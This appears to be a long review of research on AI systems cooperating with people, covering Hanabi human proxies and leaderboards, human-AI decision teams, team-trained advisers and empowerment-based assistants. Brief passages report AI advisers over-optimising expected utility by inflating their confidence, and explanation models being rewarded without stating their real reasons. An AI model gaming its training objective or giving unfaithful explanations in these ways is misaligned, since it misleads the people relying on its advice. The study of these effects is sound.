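Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation would be to test the proxies in play with people, which they acknowledge they have not done. They propose comparing people's scores and experience when playing with a proxy to those when playing with another person. Researchers could also ask participants whether they thought their partner was human. Fukushima and colleagues describe a 2019 Hanabi study that did this. In that study, 41% of the people who played with an agent designed to interpret implied meanings thought it was human, compared with 24% for a simpler agent.

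Agents could rank in a different order when paired with proxies than when paired with people, even if people couldn't tell a proxy from a person. Checking this requires having several agents play with both. No such comparison appears to have been published by early December 2026.

### Hosted testing

Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server and withhold most of the recordings to stop developers from training agents directly on the proxies. They released 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games to give entrants some human data to learn from.

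Entrants must register a test in advance, and they receive a private key that works for a single evaluation, with 1,000 games for each number of players. The server sends the agent only what a player in its seat could see, and the results go onto the public leaderboard automatically. These rules make it harder for a team to run the test repeatedly and report its best result, or to hide a bad one.

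The limit on games also makes it impractical to train on the server. A two-player game lasts about 65 moves, so 1,000 games provide about 65,000. A proxy's own reinforcement learning used more than 75,000 times as many steps. Yet 1,000 games are enough for a fairly precise average. Scores lie between 0 and 25, so their standard deviation cannot be much more than 12.5, and the standard error of the average is at most about

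12.5 / √1000 ≈ 0.4 points

These safeguards protect the particular networks on the server better than they protect the approach. Hanab.live's game logs and the training recipe are both public, so a determined team could build close copies of the proxies and train agents with them, which could raise its scores considerably. Dizdarević and colleagues trained one agent as a best response to a clone trained on the released games, and another as a best response to a clone trained on the full set of games. In two-player games with the proxies, the first scored 19.4 and the second 22.6. The second agent may have learned more about how people play or more about the quirks of these imitations, and only games with people could show which.

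### The first leaderboard

Dizdarević and colleagues tested the main existing methods with their proxies. The last column shows how badly each agent predicted people's moves in two-player games, so lower numbers are better.

| Agent | Human data used | Score, two players | Score, three players | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | not tested | 1.33 |
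| Best response to a clone | released games | 19.41 | 11.89 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 11.55 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 | 7.81 |
| Clone improved with the penalty method | released games | 12.76 | 14.03 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | written rules | 9.91 | 14.62 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 5.43 | 14.38 | not tested |
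| Clone | released games | 2.12 | 3.31 | 0.86 |

For comparison, the proxies averaged 22.76 with each other in two-player games and 20.86 in three-player games.

Off-Belief Learning came first in two-player games without using any human data. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot make good use of a small set of recorded games. That is fair as a comparison with the best method, but the recordings did help, since the best response to a clone scored almost twice as much as the self-play agent in two-player games. Imitation alone could not produce a good player from the small dataset. The method that built the strong proxies from 101,096 games reached only 12.76 when it started from the released games.

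The results for Fictitious Co-Play suggest that success in one game does not necessarily carry over to another. Its varied pool of partners worked well in Overcooked, where a person's strategy is mostly visible in where they walk. In Hanabi, a pool of self-play agents may contain many conventions but not the ones people use. Dizdarević and colleagues gave the method a large pool, with 36 agents and four versions of each, but trained the final agent only once.

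Other-Play's average combines good games with very poor ones. Its median score in two-player games was 19, so at least half of its games went reasonably well, and the rest must have averaged below 9. When it misunderstands a partner, it can lose all its points.

Predicting people and cooperating with them are quite different skills. The plain clone was the best predictor in the table but the worst teammate. The agent trained as a best response to a clone was among the worst predictors but came second in two-player games. A good partner doesn't have to do what a person would do in its place, so the prediction task is a poor substitute for playing.

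DeepSeek-R1, a language model that chose its moves by reasoning in text, has the highest three-player scores, but these deserve less weight. It played 100 games instead of 1,000, so the standard error could be as high as about 1.25 points, which is more than its lead over the next agent. The published three-player prompt also swapped the numbers of hint tokens and lives, listing three hint tokens and eight lives, so the model may have received confusing instructions.

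### Newer language models

Language models have improved at Hanabi since then. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 of them in games with two to five players, and the best two-player average was about 17.5. But models from different companies can still misinterpret each other's hints. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small version of the game in which Gemini 3 Pro hinted at GPT 5.2's two 1s to show that one was playable. GPT 5.2 treated both as useful, as many human players would, and chose a duplicate of a card already on the table when the team had only one life.

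In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play Hanabi. The model had two hours to write a program, test it with a copy of itself and revise it, and was told to make it work with unfamiliar partners. The finished program played without the model's help. In some runs, the model also received a written description of the basic H-group conventions.

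Chirra and colleagues tested the programs with the challenge's two-player proxies and with the Will-Hanabi bot, whose hand-written rules follow the same basic conventions:

| Agent | With the challenge's proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with extra randomness in training | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
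| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, told the conventions | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 21.75 | 21.97 |

These scores can be compared with one another but not with the 2025 leaderboard, because the test conditions must have differed in some way. Off-Belief Learning scored 19.70 in these tests and 21.04 on the leaderboard, while the proxies averaged 23.80 with copies of themselves, a point more than in 2025. Chirra and colleagues also played 1,024 games for each pairing, across many agents, far more than the single run an ordinary entrant gets. Jakob Foerster, one of those colleagues, helped to create the challenge.

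The best agent is trained much like the proxies. It is a neural network that learns by self-play, with an added term that rewards it for choosing the move that the program written by GPT-6 Astra would choose. The program takes the place of the clone, so the network learns human conventions from the program's rules, without any recordings of people. On its own, the program scored 17.87 with the proxies, about four points less than the network it guided.

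The second row of the table shows that higher cross-play scores don't always mean better play with the human proxies. Agents trained with extra randomness averaged 24.43 when they played with separately trained agents of their own kind, compared with 15.63 for ordinary self-play. They had almost solved the game by the standard cross-play test, but they did no better than ordinary self-play agents with the human proxies.

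### Whose play the proxies represent

Off-Belief Learning scored 19.70 with the proxies and 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot, although both partners are meant to represent the same community of players. The rule-based bot may handle unconventional hints less well, since it interprets every hint as following its rules exactly, while the proxies were trained on games played by people who sometimes break them. Whatever the reason, an agent's score with "human-like" partners can depend heavily on how the imitation was built.

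The recordings also favour successful games. Two-player games in the challenge's full dataset average 23.1 points, and the released ones include no score below 13. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* also uses games from hanab.live, but from players of all skill levels and without this selection, and those average 18.5. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the H-group system is a collection of techniques that players mix in different ways, so the data still contain a variety of styles, but these players have all studied the same system. The proxies might misread hints from a family playing Hanabi for the first time, and an agent that plays well with the proxies could confuse the family.

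Imitation may also lose some of what the trained players do. One of their conventions is the *finesse*, in which a hint about one card signals that a player should play a different card that has received no hint. *What and Where* used the convention gap described earlier to measure plays of this general kind, made just after a colour hint to another card. For people the gap was 61 points, meaning their plays succeeded far more often than the literal information would predict. For a clone trained on 1,700 of the challenge's released games, the gap was −6 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same clone had no trouble with the most common convention, playing a card straight after a colour hint.

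The hosted proxies learned from many more games and then improved through reinforcement learning, so they may have kept the finesse, but nobody has published a measurement of this. In the same experiments, clones of an AI agent imitated that agent more closely as the number of training games grew from 1,858 to 20,000, which suggests that the proxies' larger dataset would help.

### Agreement with people's ratings

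Siu and colleagues' 2025 study also tested two of the leaderboard's methods with people. Participants gave Off-Belief Learning agents high teamwork ratings and Other-Play agents low ones. Off-Belief Learning also scored higher with the proxies, at 21.04 compared with 13.91 for Other-Play. But in Siu and colleagues' own cross-play test, which used agents made by other methods, Off-Belief Learning scored lower, at 13.5 compared with 16.4. For these two methods, imitations of people predicted people's ratings better than a mixed group of AI agents did.

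Agreement on a single pair is weak evidence, since chance would produce the right order half the time. The proxies measure scores, while the participants gave ratings, and high scores don't always go with high ratings in Hanabi. The two studies also used different versions of Other-Play. But many of Siu and colleagues' participants were beginners who would not have known the H-group system. If proxies trained on expert conventions can still predict beginners' ratings, they may be measuring something more general, such as whether an agent's hints make sense at face value.

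Researchers could make a larger comparison without new participants by running all eight of Siu and colleagues' agents with the hosted proxies and checking whether the resulting ranking matches people's ratings of the seven competent agents.

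## Decision support: training an AI for the team's result

In decision support, an AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision. For example, a doctor may see a program's diagnosis next to a scan, or a judge may see a program's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A proxy for the person can be much simpler here than the clones in Overcooked and Hanabi, because it only has to predict whether the person will take the advice, not play a whole game.

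### Corrections and mistaken overrides

Researchers in this field often say *complementarity* instead of synergy when a team beats both of its members. Augmentation still requires it only to beat the person. When a person sees an AI's answer and either keeps or replaces it, the result comes down to simple bookkeeping:

team accuracy = AI accuracy + AI errors that the person corrects − correct AI answers that the person replaces with wrong ones

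Suppose an AI diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor working alone diagnoses 75. If the doctor corrects 12 of the AI's 20 errors and wrongly overrides 4 of its correct diagnoses, the team gets 80 + 12 − 4 = 88 right. This is complementarity, because the team does better than either would alone. If she corrects only 5 errors and wrongly overrides 8 correct diagnoses, the team gets 77 right, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone.

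### The average result of working together

The second outcome is more typical. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. To compare tasks with different scoring, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Teams did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

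Teams did worse than their better member by 0.27 when people chose between fixed options, but better by 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. The figure for creating comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that an AI can fill in. But in most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

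Which member was better at the task mattered even more. Teams beat both members by 0.46 when the person was better, and fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust advice about it, which would fit the results for birds and hotel reviews in the first section.

Giving people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Berger and colleagues re-analysed the same studies and found a possible reason. Teams were 0.31 behind their better member when people received explanations but never learned whether their answers were right. They were 0.30 ahead when people received both explanations and feedback, though this estimate comes from 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero.

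Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents carry out a new review covering only generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As before, teams beat people alone (by 0.53) but fell short of the better member (by 0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone, so most of this literature cannot show complementarity. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the studies being compared also differed in other ways.

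Readers also can't always tell from the word "synergy" which test a study used. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) reports significant synergy among 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI. Its baseline is the person alone, so in the terms used here it measured augmentation. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B by 23. Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with an AI is distinct from skill at solving problems alone. People who were better at taking another's perspective did better with the AI, but not when working alone.

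If a much weaker model can help people almost as much as a stronger one, an AI's own test score is a poor guide to its value as an adviser. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned 396 questions from a standard AI test into conversations between people and two language models. They found that the models' accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of people using them.

### Putting the person's choice into the training

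Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, proposed training an adviser for the team's result instead of its own accuracy. In their model, the person looks at the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the case unaided. Solving costs effort, λ, and a wrong decision costs β:

| | Correct decision | Wrong decision |
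|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let p be the AI's confidence in its recommendation and a the person's accuracy when solving a case. A person who takes the confidence at face value expects to earn

accepting: p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β

solving: a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ

Accepting is at least as good whenever

p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

If the person is always right (a = 1), the penalty for a mistake is 1, and the penalty for solving the task is 0.5, then the threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. The person accepts any recommendation with at least 75% confidence.

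Ordinary training rewards an AI for giving the correct answer a high probability in every case. Bansal and colleagues replaced this with the team's expected utility. If q is the probability that the AI gives to the correct answer, the utility of one case is

(1 + β)q − β, if the AI's confidence reaches the threshold

(1 + β)a − β − λ, if it does not

Training aims to maximize average utility. The second line depends only on the person, so the AI's accuracy on cases below the threshold doesn't affect average utility. Training can therefore reduce accuracy on those cases if this moves more cases above the threshold, where the person will use the advice.

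An invented example with 100 cases and the same costs shows how a less accurate AI can make the better team:

| | Standard AI | Team-trained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases above the threshold | 40 (38 right) | 70 (63 right) |
| Cases below the threshold | 60 (42 right) | 30 (15 right) |
| AI's own accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| Points from accepted advice | 38 − 2 = 36 | 63 − 7 = 56 |
| Points from cases the person solves | 60 × 0.5 = 30 | 30 × 0.5 = 15 |
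| Team's total | 66 | 71 |

The person alone would earn 50 points, and the two AIs alone would earn 60 and 56, so both teams achieve complementarity in points. The team with the higher total makes seven mistakes, compared with two for the other team, but it scores higher because the person solves half as many cases. This person is never wrong, so advice can save effort but cannot improve the decisions. If only accuracy mattered, the person should ignore both AIs. Bansal and colleagues used these same values for the person's accuracy and the two costs in their main experiments.

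Those experiments used a program, not people, to apply the accept-or-solve rule to two artificial datasets and four real ones (two on credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital). On an artificial dataset designed to illustrate the idea, team training cut a linear model's own accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the points earned per case from 0.59 to 0.65.

The real datasets gave the opposite result. Bansal and colleagues trained a linear model and a small neural network on each, for eight comparisons in total. Expected utility, which the training maximised, rose in six, but the points the simulated team actually earned fell in all eight.

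The two measures differ because expected utility depends on the AI's confidence. With the point values above, a correct recommendation earns 1 point whether the AI is 80% or 95% confident, but it adds 0.6 to expected utility at 80% and 0.9 at 95%. An AI can therefore raise its expected utility by becoming more confident without getting more answers right. On the hospital data, the linear model's expected utility rose from 0.69 to 0.76 while the points earned fell from 0.80 to 0.77. On one of the credit datasets, the AI learned to have low confidence in every case. The simulated person then solved every case and earned an average of 0.50 points, down from 0.58 with the standard AI.

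Bansal and colleagues checked whether a poor search for the best model had caused the fall in points earned. They reduced each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the linear model with the highest expected utility. Points still fell on five of the six datasets. This over-optimisation happened even though the simulated person behaved exactly as the training assumed.

### A test with 130 people

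Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, tested a team-trained adviser with real people. They replaced Bansal and colleagues' calculating person with one who takes advice when unsure:

final answer = the person's own answer if C > τ, otherwise the AI's answer

C is the person's confidence in their own judgement and τ is a threshold. If τ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that the person takes the advice is 1 − C. Training therefore multiplies the AI's error on each example by 1 − C. An image that people classify with 90% confidence gets a weight of 0.1, and one they classify with 50% confidence gets a weight of 0.5.

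The task was to identify pictures of five easy objects, such as parachutes and petrol pumps, and five breeds of dog. In a pilot study, 206 people classified 500 images without help. Mahmood and colleagues used the level of agreement on each image as a stand-in for confidence, then trained a model to predict it for the rest. In the main experiment, 130 new people each classified 18 images with advice from either a standard AI or a team-trained one:

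| | People alone | Standard AI alone | Team-trained AI alone | Team with standard AI | Team with team-trained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All images | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

Teams with the less accurate AI outperformed teams with the standard AI by seven points (p < 0.001). The less accurate AI gave poor advice about objects, but people mostly ignored that advice, as the model of reliance predicted. People did use its advice about dogs, which was better than the standard AI's.

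The team also did better than either the person or the AI alone, though the figures for people alone come from the pilot and from different images. Someone deciding whether to involve people at all would compare the team with the best AI available. The team's lead over the standard AI alone is two points, which is within the margin of error for the roughly 1,170 answers in each group. Mahmood and colleagues could also have trained a much better AI. They deliberately stopped training both AIs early, at about human accuracy, because a fully trained one would have been so accurate that people had little to add. The experiment is therefore good evidence that team training can improve an AI adviser of limited skill, but much weaker evidence for keeping a person in the task.

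### When people don't rely on the AI as assumed

How well a team-trained AI works with people depends on how accurately its training modeled their reliance on it. The table shows that people who accepted every recommendation, perhaps because they were tired or in a hurry, would score 67% with the team-trained AI and 73% with the standard one. This is because training made the AI worse in the cases where it was assumed that people would ignore its recommendations. Bansal and colleagues see a similar problem in their own model, in which people accept confident recommendations without further thought. They call that policy dangerous in real use and describe tests with people as an important next step.

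People might also rely on the AI too little. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, argue that an adviser loses trust when it contradicts people about things they feel sure of. In their model, the chance that an unsure person follows the advice is

r = 1 − share of confident cases in which the AI disagrees with the person

Amin and colleagues used the same set of objects and dogs to simulate people losing trust in an AI that disagrees with them on easy pictures. If it disagreed on 40% of those, people would follow its advice on the hard ones only 60% of the time. Under this assumption, an AI trained for the cases where people are unsure produced a team accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 69.1% for a standard AI. The advantage was 0.9 points, compared with seven when measured with people. The AIs in the two studies were not identical. Also, 18 pictures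 may be too few for people to lose trust, so the simulation could be closer to what happens over months of use. Nobody has tested these advisers for that long.

As a remedy, Amin and colleagues propose a pair of AIs. One imitates people's judgements in cases where people are confident, and the other specialises in cases where they are not. The system shows the advice of whichever AI is more confident. The simulated team of a person and both AIs reached 75.1%. The AIs alone reached 82.6%, so including the simulated person lowered the result by 7.5 points.

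Developers can fit the model of reliance to recorded decisions instead of assuming a rule. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained language models to express confidence in a way that leads a listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but the listener in training was simulated. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) started from recorded human decisions. Volunteers judged whether a short text was written by a person or an AI. With each text, they saw a language model's list of things to look for, but no verdict. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions and were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

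Shu and colleagues trained a small network on these decisions to predict how a reader would answer given a text and a list. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the language model that wrote the lists, with a reward of log q, where q is the predicted chance that the reader answers correctly. The logarithm gives the most weight to lists that mislead, so raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.18. A penalty kept the model close to its starting point, as in the training of the Hanabi proxies.

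The network was only moderately accurate. Given two lists for the same text, it picked the one that had helped people more in 64% of cases, counting ties as half. Still, new people who used the improved lists were right 63.8% of the time, 8 to 13 percentage points more than with any alternative. The alternatives included showing no list and training on people's preferences between explanations. The method also worked much better with the roughly 21,000 decisions made by people than with decisions from a language model told to act as a human reader.

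The same method raised accuracy on a second task, identifying a politician's party from a speech, to 61.7%, more than ten points higher than with an untrained model's explanations. These gains are augmentation. Shu and colleagues note that language models are strong detectors of AI text on their own, and the lists left out the models' verdicts. The reward depends only on whether readers reach the right answer, so a list can be rewarded without giving the model's real reasons.

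### What stronger models leave for people to add

The calculation from the start of this section shows why complementarity gets harder as AI improves. Suppose a person always corrects half of an AI's errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the team reaches 70 + 15 − 3.5 = 81.5%. With one that is right 95% of the time, it reaches 95 + 2.5 − 4.75 = 92.75%, which is worse than the AI alone. The person starts to lower accuracy once the AI is right more than about 91% of the time. People may overrule a better AI less often, but beyond that point they would have to become more careful just to avoid making the result worse.

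*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar result from a model in which the person and the AI share some of their information. A doctor and an AI may both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow on an X-ray, and a doctor who treats the AI's opinion as independent evidence will count the shadow twice. When the overlap is large, this double counting makes a weak AI do more harm than good, while a very strong AI does better alone. Complementarity exists only for AIs of intermediate strength, and that range shrinks as the overlap grows. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) likewise identifies the conditions under which the team, the person or the AI is the most accurate.

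*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people's answers could add to an AI's accuracy. The researchers gave questions on knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and deception to GPT-5-mini and to over 420 people. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions and the majority of people on 49.9%. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9%, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could not exceed about 78%. A practical rule, which used people's answers when the AI was unsure, reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above the AI alone. The AI was often just as confident when it was wrong, so its confidence was little help in finding the questions that only people got right.

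Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. They did not improve significantly where the AI was wrong. GPT-5-mini is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which make fewer errors for people to correct.

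People who are less accurate than the AI overall could still improve the team's result if their errors were different enough from the AI's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) works out how the two sets of errors must be related for a team to gain, and finds that current models do not meet these conditions on a range of forecasting tests. Prompts designed to make a model err on different questions from people had little effect.

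But a person can still improve the result when the AI is the more accurate of the two. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether court cases met the requirements for a judgment against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. The AI alone beat unaided reviewers on every requirement, but reviewers with the AI generally did better than either. They sometimes accepted wrong recommendations that they would otherwise have caught, but they gained more from adopting correct ones. They must also have corrected some of the AI's errors, since adopting its correct answers could at best have made them as accurate as the AI.

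## Assistants rewarded for widening a person's options

The advisers in the previous section trained on cases with known right answers, such as labelled photographs. An assistant helping someone write a program or steer a robot has no such answers to learn from, because it cannot observe the person's goal. One proposal is to reward the assistant for the person's *empowerment*, meaning how much their actions influence what happens next. This requires no ratings and no guess about what the person wants. For example, an assistant that clears boxes from a corridor helps the person reach whichever door they were heading for.

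### Measuring influence in bits

Let A be the person's action and S the state of the world some time later. The person's influence is the *mutual information* between the two:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S given A)

This is the same quantity as instantaneous coordination in Hanabi, with the state of the world in place of the partner's next move. H is entropy, measured in bits because the logarithms are base 2. H(S given A) is the entropy of S that remains once we know what the person did.

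Suppose a person in a grid can stay put or step in any of four directions, and picks each of the five actions equally often:

- With boxes on all four sides, every action has the same result, so the influence is 0.
- If the assistant removes all four boxes, the five actions lead to five different squares, and the influence is log 5, or 2.32 bits.
- If it removes one box, the person moves a fifth of the time, and the influence is 0.72 bits.
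- If the floor is so slippery that the person lands on one of the five squares at random, the outcomes are as varied as with no boxes. But the action tells us nothing about the outcome, so the influence is 0.

The original definition of empowerment, from 2005, is the most influence the person could have under any way of choosing actions. With one box removed, this maximum is 1 bit, which the person reaches by stepping through the gap half the time. Later work often uses *effective empowerment*, the influence the person has when behaving as they actually do, which is 0.72 bits here. Researchers can estimate it from recordings of behaviour.

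### From boxes to a lunar lander

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared this reward with the more obvious approach of inferring the person's goal. In their grid, blocks hemmed in a simulated person on all four sides, and an assistant could move the blocks:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
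| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was faster when the list of candidate goals was short and included the right one. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue, so both stayed stuck. Maximising empowerment avoided this, though the person took a longer route.

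Du and colleagues then tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot that could not see the flags shared the controls. Its reward was

reward = game reward + c × estimated empowerment

True empowerment takes too long to compute during play, so the researchers instead simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. Each person played 50 games with the empowerment copilot and 50 with one trained on the game reward alone, and both copilots kept learning during play. The empowerment copilot raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33% (p < 0.0001), mainly because it had learned to keep the lander steady.

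Participants also said that this copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their control over the lander higher (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The reward was meant to increase people's control, but this is only weak evidence that they felt more of it.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to more complex settings by training a network to compare two predictions:

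reward = log P(future state, given the person's action) − log P(future state, without knowing the action)

The average of this difference over many moments is the mutual information. In Overcooked's Cramped Room, a cloned human scored 91 points with the resulting assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, and 39 with one that tried to infer the human's reward. In Coordination Ring, the gain over the random assistant was small in absolute terms, from 6.0 points to 8.4. The study did not include real people.

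Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person can reach every state and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Real goals are not spread evenly. For example, a cook wants soup on the counter far more often than onions scattered around the kitchen.

### Teaching a coding assistant where to stop

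Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then makes a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used empowerment to decide where a suggestion should end. Their method works on existing text:

1. Collect finished programs. The researchers used 4,138 questions from Codeforces, a programming competition site, with one attempted solution to each.
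2. Cut each program at a random point. The part before the cut stands for what the programmer has typed so far.
3. Have a language model that has not seen the question estimate how likely each next *token* (a word or piece of a word) is in the rest of the program.
4. Keep the longest continuation that is still predictable as a whole.
5. Fine-tune the assistant to suggest exactly that continuation when it sees the part before the cut.

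Step 4 uses a threshold η. The continuation has i tokens, where

i = the largest number for which −log P(next i tokens, given the text so far) < η

This is the same as requiring the continuation's probability to stay above 2^(−η). The main simulations use η = 0.32, which gives a cut-off of 0.80. Suppose the programmer has typed `for i in`, and the program continues with `range(n):` and then `total` on the next line. If the five tokens of `range(n):` have probabilities of 0.97, 0.99, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99, their product is 0.84, which is above the cut-off. If `total` has a probability of 0.30, because the loop could do many other things, the product falls to 0.25. The assistant therefore learns to suggest `range(n):` and leave the next line to the programmer.

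The link to empowerment is an inequality:

I(next token; future text) = H(next token) − H(next token given future text) ≤ H(next token)

When the next token is easy to predict (its entropy is low), the programmer has little influence by typing it. The assistant therefore types it and returns control where the programmer's choice could matter. Training uses empowerment only to choose which stretches of text the assistant learns to imitate, and doesn't compute a reward for the assistant's own suggestions.

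### Simulated programmers and 18 real ones

For the first test, a language model called Gemma 3 27B played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It accepted or rejected each suggestion, then wrote up to ten tokens of its own, for up to 50 rounds. With Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant, the results were:

| Assistant | Problems solved | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to stop by the empowerment rule | 17.6% | 67.0% |
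| Trained to suggest the next 20 tokens | 7.0% | 23.1% |
| Trained to suggest the next 10 tokens | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Untrained, limited to 10 tokens | 6.4% | 64.9% |
| Untrained, no limit | 6.4% | 38.3% |

The short suggestions of the untrained assistant were accepted almost as often but did not help solve more problems, so acceptance is a poor measure of help. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a score that also counts effort:

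score = 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written) for a correct program, and 0 for a wrong one

A correct program that required reading 500 tokens and writing 200 would score 0.86. The empowerment assistant came first on this measure too, but the researchers chose the weights for reading and writing rather than measuring them in people.

Gemma had also written the training solutions, so the assistant had learned to predict the same programmer it was tested with. Carroll and colleagues had used separate clones for training and testing to avoid this problem in Overcooked. The comparison with the two other trained assistants is still fair, because they learned from the same solutions. The paper's summary reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the largest improvement over any such baseline in its tables is about 191%.

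For the second test, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems. They spent 25 minutes without help, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. Neither they nor the researcher knew which assistant was which. The comparison was with an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens:

| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
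| People who found it more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The reported p-value for the 78% preference is 0.015, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 52% to 94%. The difference in relevance was not significant (p = 0.24).

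The difference in acceptance rate has a much smaller p-value (0.0002), but that is close to the value one gets by treating all of the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent, when they came from only 18 people, each with their own habits. Although people accepted a higher share of the empowerment assistant's suggestions, they accepted fewer in total, on average about 17 compared with 21 from the other assistant. They preferred the assistant that wrote less for them, which fits the aim of staying out of the way. The study does not report whether they solved the problem more often or faster, which was the result that had improved most in simulation.

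The assistant in the human study also used a different threshold, η = 4, which the researchers chose after a pilot study with people. This lowers the cut-off from 0.80 to about 0.06. In the example above, the assistant would write `total` and continue past the first real decision. Any benefit may therefore come from making fewer and shorter suggestions, rather than from stopping where the programmer has most influence. Comparing it with an assistant that makes equally few and short suggestions, but stops at arbitrary points, would distinguish the two explanations.

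People accepted about 8% of suggestions, while the simulated programmer accepted 67%. Part of the reason must be that the simulated programmer had instructions to accept any helpful suggestion that introduced no bug, whereas people could ignore suggestions and keep typing.

### A Minecraft helper that infers the goal

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach by training an assistant to work out what the person wants. They used an *assistance game*, in which the person and the assistant share a reward but only the person knows what earns it. The person sees the plan of a house in the block-building game Minecraft, while the assistant sees only the building site and what the person does. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1. There are about 10^400 possible goals, too many to list.

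With ordinary reinforcement learning, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because nearly every block it placed early in training was wrong. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these estimates to plan ahead. If the network estimates an 80% chance that a position needs a wooden block, placing one earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. At 40%, the average is −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait and watch.

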